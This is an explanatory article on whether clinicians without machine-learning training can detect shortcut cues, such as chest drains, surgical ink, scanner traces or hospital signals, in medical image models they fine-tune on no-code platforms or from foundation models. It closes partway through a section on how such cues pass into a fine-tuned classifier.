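# Can Domain Experts Without Machine-Learning Training Detect Shortcuts in the Models They Fine-Tune?

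## What is a shortcut, and how do people without machine-learning training come to fine-tune models?

A shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning model learns from a cue that predicts the label in its training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. For example, a program meant to find pneumonia on chest X-rays may learn to recognise which hospital took the image, and it will do well as long as that hospital sees more pneumonia than the others. The spurious cue is whatever mark in the image identifies the hospital. For a long time, shortcuts mostly concerned the engineers who built such programs. Now doctors and other domain experts, who know a subject but have no training in machine learning, can build them too by adapting a large ready-made model to their own data without writing code. Unlike most engineers, doctors know what pneumonia looks like, but they may never have heard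 of shortcuts.

### One model, from photographs to score

Papilledema is swelling of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It results from raised pressure inside the skull, which can come from a brain tumour. Deposits in the disc called drusen can look much the same, and a doctor who mistakes them for papilledema may send the patient for a needless lumbar puncture. *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (Shenoy, Samra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clinical team in Leicester with little coding experience trained models to tell the two apart.

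The team gathered 813 near-infrared photographs from 289 patients and labeled each one papilledema, drusen or normal. They put 80% of the patients into a training set and the other 20% into a test set. During training, software repeatedly runs a photograph through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers usually set aside a third portion, the validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training or which candidate model to keep. The test set should play no part in those decisions, because it is used to estimate how well the model works on new patients.

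Medical authors use "validation" loosely. *Democratizing Artificial Intelligence Imaging Analysis With Automated Machine Learning* (Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial for clinicians, uses "internal validation" for a test on the held-out part of the original dataset and "external validation" for a test on entirely separate data, ideally from other clinics with different practices and equipment. The Leicester team did no external validation and listed this as a limitation of the study.

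Few people would train a large image network from scratch on 813 photographs. The platforms in Leicester started with models pretrained on large collections of ordinary pictures and trained them further on photographs of optic discs, a process called fine-tuning. A foundation model is a pretrained model large and broad enough to be adapted to many different tasks. The best Leicester model reached an AUROC of 0.90 for papilledema, which means it would score a random photograph with the condition higher than a random one without it about 90% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

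### Four ways for a good model to be bad

Staff in Leicester switched on one scanner setting, enhanced depth imaging, only when they suspected buried drusen. There is no evidence that the setting affected the accompanying photographs, and the models did worst on drusen. But if it had left a faint trace in them, a model could have used the trace to label photographs "drusen". It would have scored well on the test patients, because the same staff had used the setting in the same way on them, and failed at a hospital that uses the setting on everybody.

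An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training images, exposes overfitting but not a shortcut. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training images, so it does badly on new ones. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that work on held-out data of the same kind but fail on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures indicated that the researchers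 wanted the network to use shape.

Leakage is a fault in how the training or the test is set up. In the usual definition, repeated in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), it is information about the answer that would not legitimately be available when the model makes a real prediction. The Leicester team divided its data by patient so that the model could not train on one photograph of an eye and then recognise the same eye in the test. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain tumour scans, lists images of the same patient in both sets as a form of leakage, along with near-identical images in both sets and the use of test data to choose or tune the model. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

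Unlike leakage, a scanner trace will still be present when the model is used on real patients, but it carries no information about disease. Usage varies, and *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) classes image geometry and batch differences in mammography collections as leakage, where other authors would call them spurious cues. Leakage and shortcuts can also hide each other. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* points out that a model that has memorised a scan does not need a shortcut, and that a test made of memorised scans will never reveal one.

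A mislabelled dataset contains wrong answers. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used people's reported sex as the label. For one test photograph, the model's answer matched the genetic record but not the reported sex, so it was counted as an error. In Leicester, the risk of mislabelling came from grading how severe the swelling was. Agreement between doctors on this task can be as low as 49%, so three graders reached a consensus on each image. Better labels fix this problem but don't remove shortcuts, which can arise even when every label is correct.

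### Why training favours the easy cue

Models learn shortcuts partly because nobody specifies which rule they should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a standard exercise, sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The model receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Training only reduces the model's error, and a rule about water reduces it if most waterbirds appear in front of water.

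That explains why a model can take a shortcut, but not why it would do so instead of learning about beaks and feet. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines what makes a model favour one cue over another. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it. The researchers generated artificial datasets with two cues each. The core cue pointed to the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, at 85% in one set of experiments, but 64 times as strong in the input. The best possible classifier would give more weight to the more reliable cue, but the networks were biased towards the stronger one. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and purely linear models showed little.

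Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square, using the colour of each as a cue to the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. This is a concern in medical imaging, where a scanner's texture fills the whole frame and an early lesion may fill very little of it.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule *p* has a total cost of

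L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits wasted per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. An idealised learner picks the rule with the lowest total. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple rule wins, even if it is the less accurate one. The sound rule overtakes it only when N exceeds

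(L_sound − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_sound).

If the sound rule took 2,000 more bits to write down and saved half a bit per image (both numbers are invented), it would save bits overall only with more than 4,000 images, and the Leicester team had 813.

Real networks are not ideal compressors, but in experiments with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between cues much as the theory predicts. The length of a rule's description also depends on what the learner already knows, so pretraining shifts the threshold, in a direction that can't be determined from the formula alone. More data does not always prevent shortcuts. The theory predicts that, with enough data, a learner will start to exploit cues tied to particular sources that were too complicated to be worth learning from a smaller dataset. Geirhos and colleagues had already observed that very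 large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

A model that picks up an easy cue early in training does not always learn the real one later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this in a simple setting, where a two-layer network has to learn whether exactly one of two inputs is on while a simpler spurious cue is also present. The spurious cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

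### Who decides that a cue is spurious

A person has to know the subject to tell which cues are relevant to a task and which are spurious, because no calculation on the training data can determine this. The Darmstadt survey, *Navigating Shortcuts*, notes that if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant cue and the shape of the bird the spurious one. Even a cue that matches the label perfectly can be irrelevant. Some spurious cues come from the world, since waterbirds really do spend time near water, and others come from how someone collected the data, for instance if a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures.

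The Leicester patients provide a medical example. In an earlier analysis of the same hospital database, small bright masses around the optic disc appeared on the scans of 65% of papilledema patients and 68% of drusen patients. Eye specialists regard these masses as a general sign of trouble in the optic nerve head that does not distinguish between the two conditions. If a smaller sample had happened to show them mostly in papilledema patients, a model could have relied on them and still had a good test score. A neuro-ophthalmologist would have recognized the mistake if someone had told them what the model was using.

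Retina specialists cannot readily tell a man's retina from a woman's, but the clinicians on Korot's team built a model that does so with an AUROC of 0.93, without writing machine-learning code. An expert therefore cannot dismiss a cue because no textbook lists it, or count on seeing every cue that a model can use. Experts need subject knowledge to judge a cue once somebody has named it, but that knowledge is much less dependable for finding one.

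### Building a model without code

Domain experts usually train models on no-code platforms, services that build a model from labelled examples through a graphical interface. In 2019, Livia Faes and colleagues showed that health professionals with no coding experience could build medical image classifiers this way, according to *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* (Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026). *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification* (Edward Korot and others, 2021) compared six platforms on four medical datasets. Average F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive results that are correct, ranged from 72.0 for Apple's tool to 93.9 for Amazon's. In 2023, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues listed 19 automated tools for medical images, 13 of which required no code.

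*Deploy your own machine learning model with no coding expertise* (Singh and Agrawal, 2025), written by two hospital residents, sets out the steps for training an image model on Google's platform, Vertex AI. The user uploads and labels the images, divides them into training, validation and test sets or lets the platform do it, and starts the training. The platform then reports the model's scores, and the user can put the model online and feed it new images. The residents used 100 images, including ten for testing, to build a detector for bowel polyps. Training took 2 hours and 43 minutes. The detector's recall was 54.5%, meaning that it missed nearly half the polyps, but the residents still judged the result effective.

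Products differ in how much else they let the user decide. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2022) tested three in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*. One let users choose the resizing method and training effort, another let them blur, crop or flip the training images, and the third let them choose the type of network. Training took from about three minutes to almost 27 hours, depending on the product. No-code tools can produce a working classifier, since the best of the three got 75.3% of the internal test images right, compared with 67.3% for a model the same doctors had earlier built with code from the same images.

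The platform hides the steps it automates. Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* that the user cannot see how the software chose and adjusted the training settings. It can even be unclear whether the user is fine-tuning a pretrained model or training one from scratch. Ribeiro, Nakayama and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals* that their platforms, including Vertex AI, started from pretrained models. However, *Code-free automated machine learning for OCT-based classification of vitreoretinal interface diseases* reports that Vertex AI trained its model from scratch, and that the underlying architecture was not accessible.

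By 2026 medical teams were routinely using these services for small studies, sometimes with very high scores. Bachir and colleagues trained a Vertex AI model to sort brain scans into five rare disorders, and it classified all 200 test images correctly. They warned that shortcuts might have contributed, because their images came from a public collection without patient identifiers and scans of the same person could have been in both the training and test sets. A high summary score can also hide ordinary errors. In *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs*, a model with an average precision of 0.987 missed about 23% of the fractures.

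The newer route is the coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs the training code from a plain-language request. Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated something like this in 2024, suggesting that language models could help non-experts with the coding and the other steps, as long as people checked the output.

### Three roles and three achievements

Whether a doctor can spot a shortcut is a different question for a model's builder, its auditor and the clinician who uses it, but studies often mix these questions. The builder chooses the images and labels, and can inspect them, change them and retrain the model. An auditor receives a finished model and judges it as a whole from its results on many cases, perhaps without seeing the training data. The clinician sees one patient and one prediction at a time.

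The people who built the Leicester models also judged them, while an eye doctor who might one day use one would be in the clinician's position. A shortcut is a pattern across cases, so a person's position affects whether they can detect it. If the hypothetical depth-imaging shortcut were real, a clinician looking at a photograph of drusen correctly labelled "drusen" would see no sign of it. An auditor could sort the errors by scanner setting, and the builder could ask on site who had switched the setting on and why.

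A person may also suspect a fault without being able to name the cue behind it, or name the cue without proving that the animal or model uses it. Each step is harder than the one before. Geirhos and colleagues retell a laboratory story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour. Because rats have poor colour vision, the researchers running the experiment suspected that something was wrong. They then identified the smell of the paint as the cue, and proved it by controlling for smell, which made the rats' apparent talent disappear.

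Most no-code studies name possible shortcuts without testing for them. Bachir and colleagues listed candidates including image resolution, colour format and the curator's selection of pictures for sharpness and contrast, but tested none of them. *Cloud-Based Artificial Intelligence Classification of Common Intracranial Tumors on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* acknowledges that nobody checked whether the model relied on image borders, annotations or scanner characteristics.

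Korot and colleagues got somewhat further with the retinal photographs. Their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, but the camera was different there and the patients had more eye disease, so they could not identify a cause from the drop alone. When they divided the Moorfields photographs by the health of the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, the model was right for 85.4% of those with a healthy fovea and 69.4% of those with disease there. This region of the eye therefore probably affects the model's predictions, but they could not say what the model picks up there.

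## Which shortcuts have medical models learned, and how were they found?

Studies published between 2018 and 2022 found the best-known medical shortcuts. The networks in those studies are small and old by current standards, but researchers have since found similar faults in newer ones. The cues that networks use as shortcuts differ mainly in how easily a person can see them. Some are objects that an expert can name, such as a tube in a patient's chest. Others are visible properties of the whole image, such as its framing or sharpness. Networks can also use signals in the pixels that no human sees.

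### Drains, ink and colour patches

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain to let the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the patients whose pneumothorax it had missed had no drain.

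The radiologist then went through the test set and recorded which pneumothoraces had a drain. This let the team run a subgroup test, measuring performance separately on cases with and without the suspected cue. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain, and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who are in much more danger.

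This gap does not prove that the model relied on drains, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and small ones are harder to see. Later work strengthened the drain explanation. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result using an automatic drain detector instead of a radiologist's labels. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the difference in pneumothorax models' performance between men and women was significant when each sex had drains at its natural rate, but not when the researchers balanced the data by drain. An auditor comparing only the sexes would have found a real gap but could easily have missed its main cause. The problem still matters because clinicians can now build pneumothorax models themselves with coding agents, as in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026).

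Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma detector, already approved as a medical device in Europe, on photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without ink. On the 107 harmless moles, the ink increased the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Both sets of photographs showed the same lesions, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

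The AUROC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because it depends only on how a model ranks cases, and the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. Somebody who checked only the AUROC could have missed most of the damage. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image said to have influenced a prediction, also highlighted the ink. Cropping the photographs closely around the lesions reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than on the unmarked photographs, perhaps because it also removed other things around the lesions that had misled the model.

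A more recent example involves the coloured calibration patches that appear in some photographs in ISIC, a public archive of skin images. In the training set for *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), 47% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones had a patch. The researchers fine-tuned five networks pretrained on everyday photographs, then inserted patches into test images of malignant lesions. One standard network, ResNet18, classified 57% of the malignant lesions correctly without a patch and 37% with one.

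All five networks had an average accuracy between 83% and 86%, which largely hid the problem. The two vision transformers, a newer type of network, were no less vulnerable to the shortcut, and one of them got only 12% of images right in its worst group. Le and colleagues knew about the patches from earlier studies, so their experiment measured the shortcut but did not test how easily someone would have discovered it.

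### Framing, contrast and blur

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built detectors from two collections of chest X-rays, one containing only patients with the disease and the other only patients without it. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The networks' AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere, a loss of roughly half their advantage over guessing.

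To check other explanations, the team tried simpler networks, which had the same problem. The original networks also had it when the team counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray.

The team first used saliency maps to find the cues. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the edges or the diaphragm to look for COVID-19. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as the disease would, but it often changed the markers and the brightness of the borders too.

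Both methods only suggested cues, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays to test those cues. In one example, they put the marker from a positive image into a negative one, and the model's estimate that the patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. They repeated the swap with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimate. A radiologist could point to a marker, but shoulder position is harder to notice because every chest X-ray has shoulders, and a person would have to compare many images to see that they sit higher in one group.

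Removing the visible markers does not necessarily fix such a model. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, point out that earlier researchers cut chest X-rays down to the lungs alone and still found shortcuts. They suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine, its settings and the image-processing software.

The researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves. They altered the sharpness of one half and trained networks to tell the halves apart, then did the same with contrast. None of the X-rays showed disease, so the networks could learn only the alteration and nothing about COVID-19. The researchers then ran these networks on collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, a widely available collection, the sharpness network separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84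 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A COVID-19 detector trained on COVIDx had an AUROC of 1.00 on its own test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a detector trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group whose positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same period. That detector scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. A doctor choosing between the two by their scores on their own test sets would have picked the COVIDx detector, which did worse on outside data. Contrast and sharpness may not account for the COVIDx detector's whole drop, since COVIDx mixes sources that can differ in other ways.

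In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "framing sensitivity" to mean a model's tendency to change its answer when the surroundings of the medical evidence change but the evidence doesn't. They measured it by how much of a saliency map fell outside the lungs. In a follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), they also penalised a network during training if it depended too heavily on brightness, texture or shape. Its F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

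The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the improvement may not carry over to a new hospital. The researchers also added flipped and rotated copies of some X-rays before dividing the data, so versions of the same X-ray may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish objects with a clear location, such as plasters and rulers, from changes without one, such as the slight colour shift between two scanners. They looked for both in skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Their software picks out unusual images or unusual features inside the network, and a person then judges whether each is medically valid. Some cues are hard to remove even once found, because a ruler may cover part of a lesion, or a network may represent the colours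 of a melanoma together with ordinary variation in skin tone.

### Hospitals, scanners and other signals that nobody sees

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was trained on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Only 1.2% of the NIH images had a pneumonia label, compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

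The combined score of 0.931 was misleading because much of it came from telling the two hospitals apart. On each hospital's patients separately, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana therefore doesn't show that it got worse in a new place, since it did about as well there as at its better home hospital.

A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians put metal tokens on patients to mark left and right, and the style of these tokens often identified the hospital, but the network could also identify it from other parts of the image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They thought the other differences might come from how each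 hospital took, processed or compressed its images.

To find out whether a pneumonia model would use this information, the team made five training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, but divided the cases differently between the hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals' test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there, but the scores on the two hospitals' images clearly rose when the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia.

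Using data from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later learned that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted, so that air looked white. Anybody can see that an X-ray is inverted, but the researchers noticed the pattern only when they reviewed the images by hand.

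In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) exposed a shortcut without having to see the cue. They had 23,602 hip X-rays, with records of each patient and of how the hospital had handled the scan. From the image alone, their models could identify the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79, and fractures with 0.78. A model given no image, only hospital information such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures better, at 0.89.

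The team then changed the test set, choosing patients without a fracture who resembled those with one, so that the matched characteristics no longer helped to predict the answer. When they matched age and sex, the fracture model still scored 0.76. The score fell to 0.67 when they also matched body mass index, pain and recent falls. Adding the hospital information lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned very little about what a broken hip looks like.

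Age and a recent fall are more defensible cues than the choice of scanner, because they affect the risk of a fracture and the scanner does not. But even a defensible cue can mislead a doctor who doesn't know the model is using it. A doctor who already suspects a fracture because the patient is old and has fallen may take the model's answer as separate evidence, when it is partly based on the same facts.

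Badgeley and colleagues applied the test to another hip-fracture model, developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, which shows that a model can pass, although the test was less thorough because that dataset had fewer characteristics to match.

### When a model can read an attribute but may not use it

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task that radiologists widely believe they can't do. The networks' AUROC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had contributed no training data.

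The researchers tried to find what the networks used to predict race, but could not. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and disease labels with at most 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers removed the information about bone density. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough, and some networks could predict race from images so heavily filtered that a person could not make out any anatomy.

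These results concern networks trained to predict race. Training a network to find pneumonia rewards it for identifying race only if that helps it predict the pneumonia labels, and even then the network may rely on something else. Similarly, Zech and colleagues showed that the hospital could be identified from an X-ray, but they needed the experiment with altered pneumonia rates to show that a pneumonia model would use this information. Calling an attribute a shortcut requires showing that the diagnosis depends on it and that the dependence fails when conditions change. Gichoya and colleagues worry that a model could use race to make worse decisions about some patients and that nobody looking at the images would notice. They say the ability to predict race is not itself the important issue.

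The finding may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at different institutions, but were much worse at predicting race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

A signal that experts cannot see may also be medically useful. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes earlier work in which networks used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt. This offered a way to reduce racial disparities in pain that doctors could not explain.

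A model can also perform poorly on one group of patients without having learned a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide hip model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which is enough to explain the difference. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that good average accuracy also hid failures on particular findings in newer models that process both images and text.

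The table compares the main cases. Most of the teams combined several kinds of knowledge, so the last column is a judgement about which kind mattered most.

| Study | Cue | Can a person see it? | Size of the effect | What exposed it | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drains | Yes, as an object | AUROC 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without | Review of errors, then a subgroup test | Clinical to name the cue, both to measure it |
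| Winkler and colleagues | Surgical ink | Yes, as an object | Specificity 84.1% without ink, 45.8% with it | Photographs of the same lesions with and without ink | Mainly clinical |
| Le and colleagues | Colour patches | Yes, as an object | 57% of malignant lesions correct without a patch, 37% with one | Patches inserted into test images | Machine learning, for a cue already known |
| DeGrave and colleagues | Markers, borders, shoulder position | Partly objects, partly diffuse | AUROC above 0.99 internally, 0.70–0.76 externally | External validation, saliency maps, generated and edited images | Both, but mostly machine learning |
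| Zhang and colleagues | Contrast and sharpness | Diffuse | AUROC 1.00 internally, 0.57–0.61 externally | Networks trained to detect each cue | Machine learning and imaging physics |
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital and department | Partly, but many traces are invisible | AUROC 0.931 internally, 0.815 externally | External validation and altered pneumonia rates | Both |
| Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner, patient and order details | Mostly no | AUROC 0.78 before matching, 0.52 after | Patients matched on hospital records | Both |
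| Gichoya and colleagues | Race | No | No diagnostic loss measured | Networks trained to predict race | Machine learning |

### What an expert can hope to find

Experts have the best chance of detecting shortcuts based on objects in the image, because they know why the objects are there. Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax, and they mark a mole with ink because they already find it suspicious. A radiologist or dermatologist could list many such cues before training a model, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that a list protects only against the cues its author thinks of.

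Reviewing a model's errors can reveal cues that nobody had listed, but the reviewer may have to notice something missing. For example, the patients whose pneumothorax the model missed lacked the chest tube that most other pneumothorax patients had.

Software can make the pattern easier to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple program to group the pneumothorax images by how the network represented them. In the group with many errors, 17% of the patients had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. Someone comparing the two groups would have a good chance of identifying the difference. The program was little help on a collection of bone X-rays, where metal hardware was about equally common in both groups.

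To find a diffuse cue, an expert has to start by comparing groups of images. Average images can help, and using them requires no knowledge of how a network works. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the X-rays in each of their four collections, and the averages differed visibly in their markers and borders. An expert who knows that the positive and negative images came from different places has good reason to make such a comparison. But an expert who sees that one group is slightly sharper still doesn't know whether a model uses sharpness. Zhang and colleagues had to train special networks just to measure how well sharpness predicted the label.

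Studying the images more closely will not reveal signals that nobody can see, but an expert may know what the hospital recorded about the images, such as the scanner, the ward and the urgency of the order. Badgeley and colleagues used records like these to find their shortcut, though they also needed the statistical skill to match patients. This method cannot reveal an unrecorded cue that is unrelated to anything in the records.

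Finding one cue does not rule out others. Even if a radiologist had spotted the metal tokens in Zech's X-rays and covered them up, a network could still have recognised the hospital from most of the remaining image. Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. Zech and colleagues point out that drains accompany pneumothoraces in hospitals generally, so a model that relies on drains might do well elsewhere and still miss patients who arrive at an emergency department without a drain.

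No clinician without machine-learning training found a shortcut in their own model in any of these cases. The radiologist who noticed the missing drains worked at an institute for machine learning, and Zech's team included doctors but trained its own networks. The ink study is the closest to something a clinic could do by itself. Apart from the saliency maps, it required only a surgical pen, a camera and the scores the device already produced, although someone first had to suspect that the ink was affecting those scores.

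## Does starting from a foundation model prevent shortcuts?

Starting from a foundation model does not prevent shortcuts, although it may make some less likely. Pretraining gives a model better features for recognising disease, but also features that reveal the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age and sex. Fine-tuning on a small local dataset can then lead the model to predict the label from one of these features. The domain expert has also never seen most of the data the model was trained on.

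### The case for and the case against

The main argument for foundation models is that they need fewer labelled examples. A model trained on few examples can learn a simple spurious rule instead of a sound but complicated one. A pretrained model already represents features such as blood vessels or the edges of the lungs, so it may need much less further training to learn the sound rule. In *Route-and-Execute*, Vassef, Shimgekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma, a Google model for medical images and text, on two collections of eye images together. Its accuracy at grading diabetic eye disease rose from 55% to 74%, compared with 53% for an earlier published benchmark. Only 1,080 of the training images were labelled for that task, but the other collection added more than 97,000 retinal scans, which may have helped. The test photographs came from the same collection as the 1,080, so we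 can't tell from the score which cues the model used.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found in a direct comparison that networks trained from scratch had a worse shortcut problem than fine-tuned ones. However, the comparison used images of everyday objects and celebrity faces, not medical scans.

In medicine the evidence is less direct. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and reports, without changing MedCLIP. The classifiers' AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with a chest drain and 0.812 on images without one. The older network that Oakden-Rayner's team examined scored 0.94 and 0.77, so MedCLIP looks much less dependent on drains.

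Two problems weaken the comparison. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain, and a model can't use drains to rank patients who all have one. Software labeled the drains for these patients, marking one in 10,494 of 22,931 images, but it had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested MedCLIP and five similar models without fine-tuning them. They measured whether each X-ray matched a phrase naming the disease better than a phrase for a normal scan. Five of the six models were better at detecting pneumothorax in patients who had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset. As with the older network, part of the gap may exist because many undrained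 cases are smaller. Still, a doctor who downloads such a model may begin local training with one that already detects the disease better in treated patients.

### How a cue passes into the fine-tuned classifier

A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. RAD-DINO, a model for chest X-rays, produces 768 numbers per image. Pretraining favors features that capture differences between images, including the texture a scanner leaves in them, so some combination of the 768 numbers may well indicate which scanner took the image.

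The simplest kind of fine-tuning leaves these features alone and trains only the last layer, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all the weights start at zero and the classifier initially gives every patient the average risk. The first training step then changes the weight of feature *j* in proportion to

average of (y − ȳ) × x_j

where y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, ȳ is the share of sick patients, and x_j is the value of the feature. This is the covariance between the feature and the label. If most of the sick patients came from one scanner, a feature that tracks the scanner gets a large weight. If both groups used the scanners equally, it gets none at this step. Later steps take the other features into account, but they too only reduce the error on the local data.

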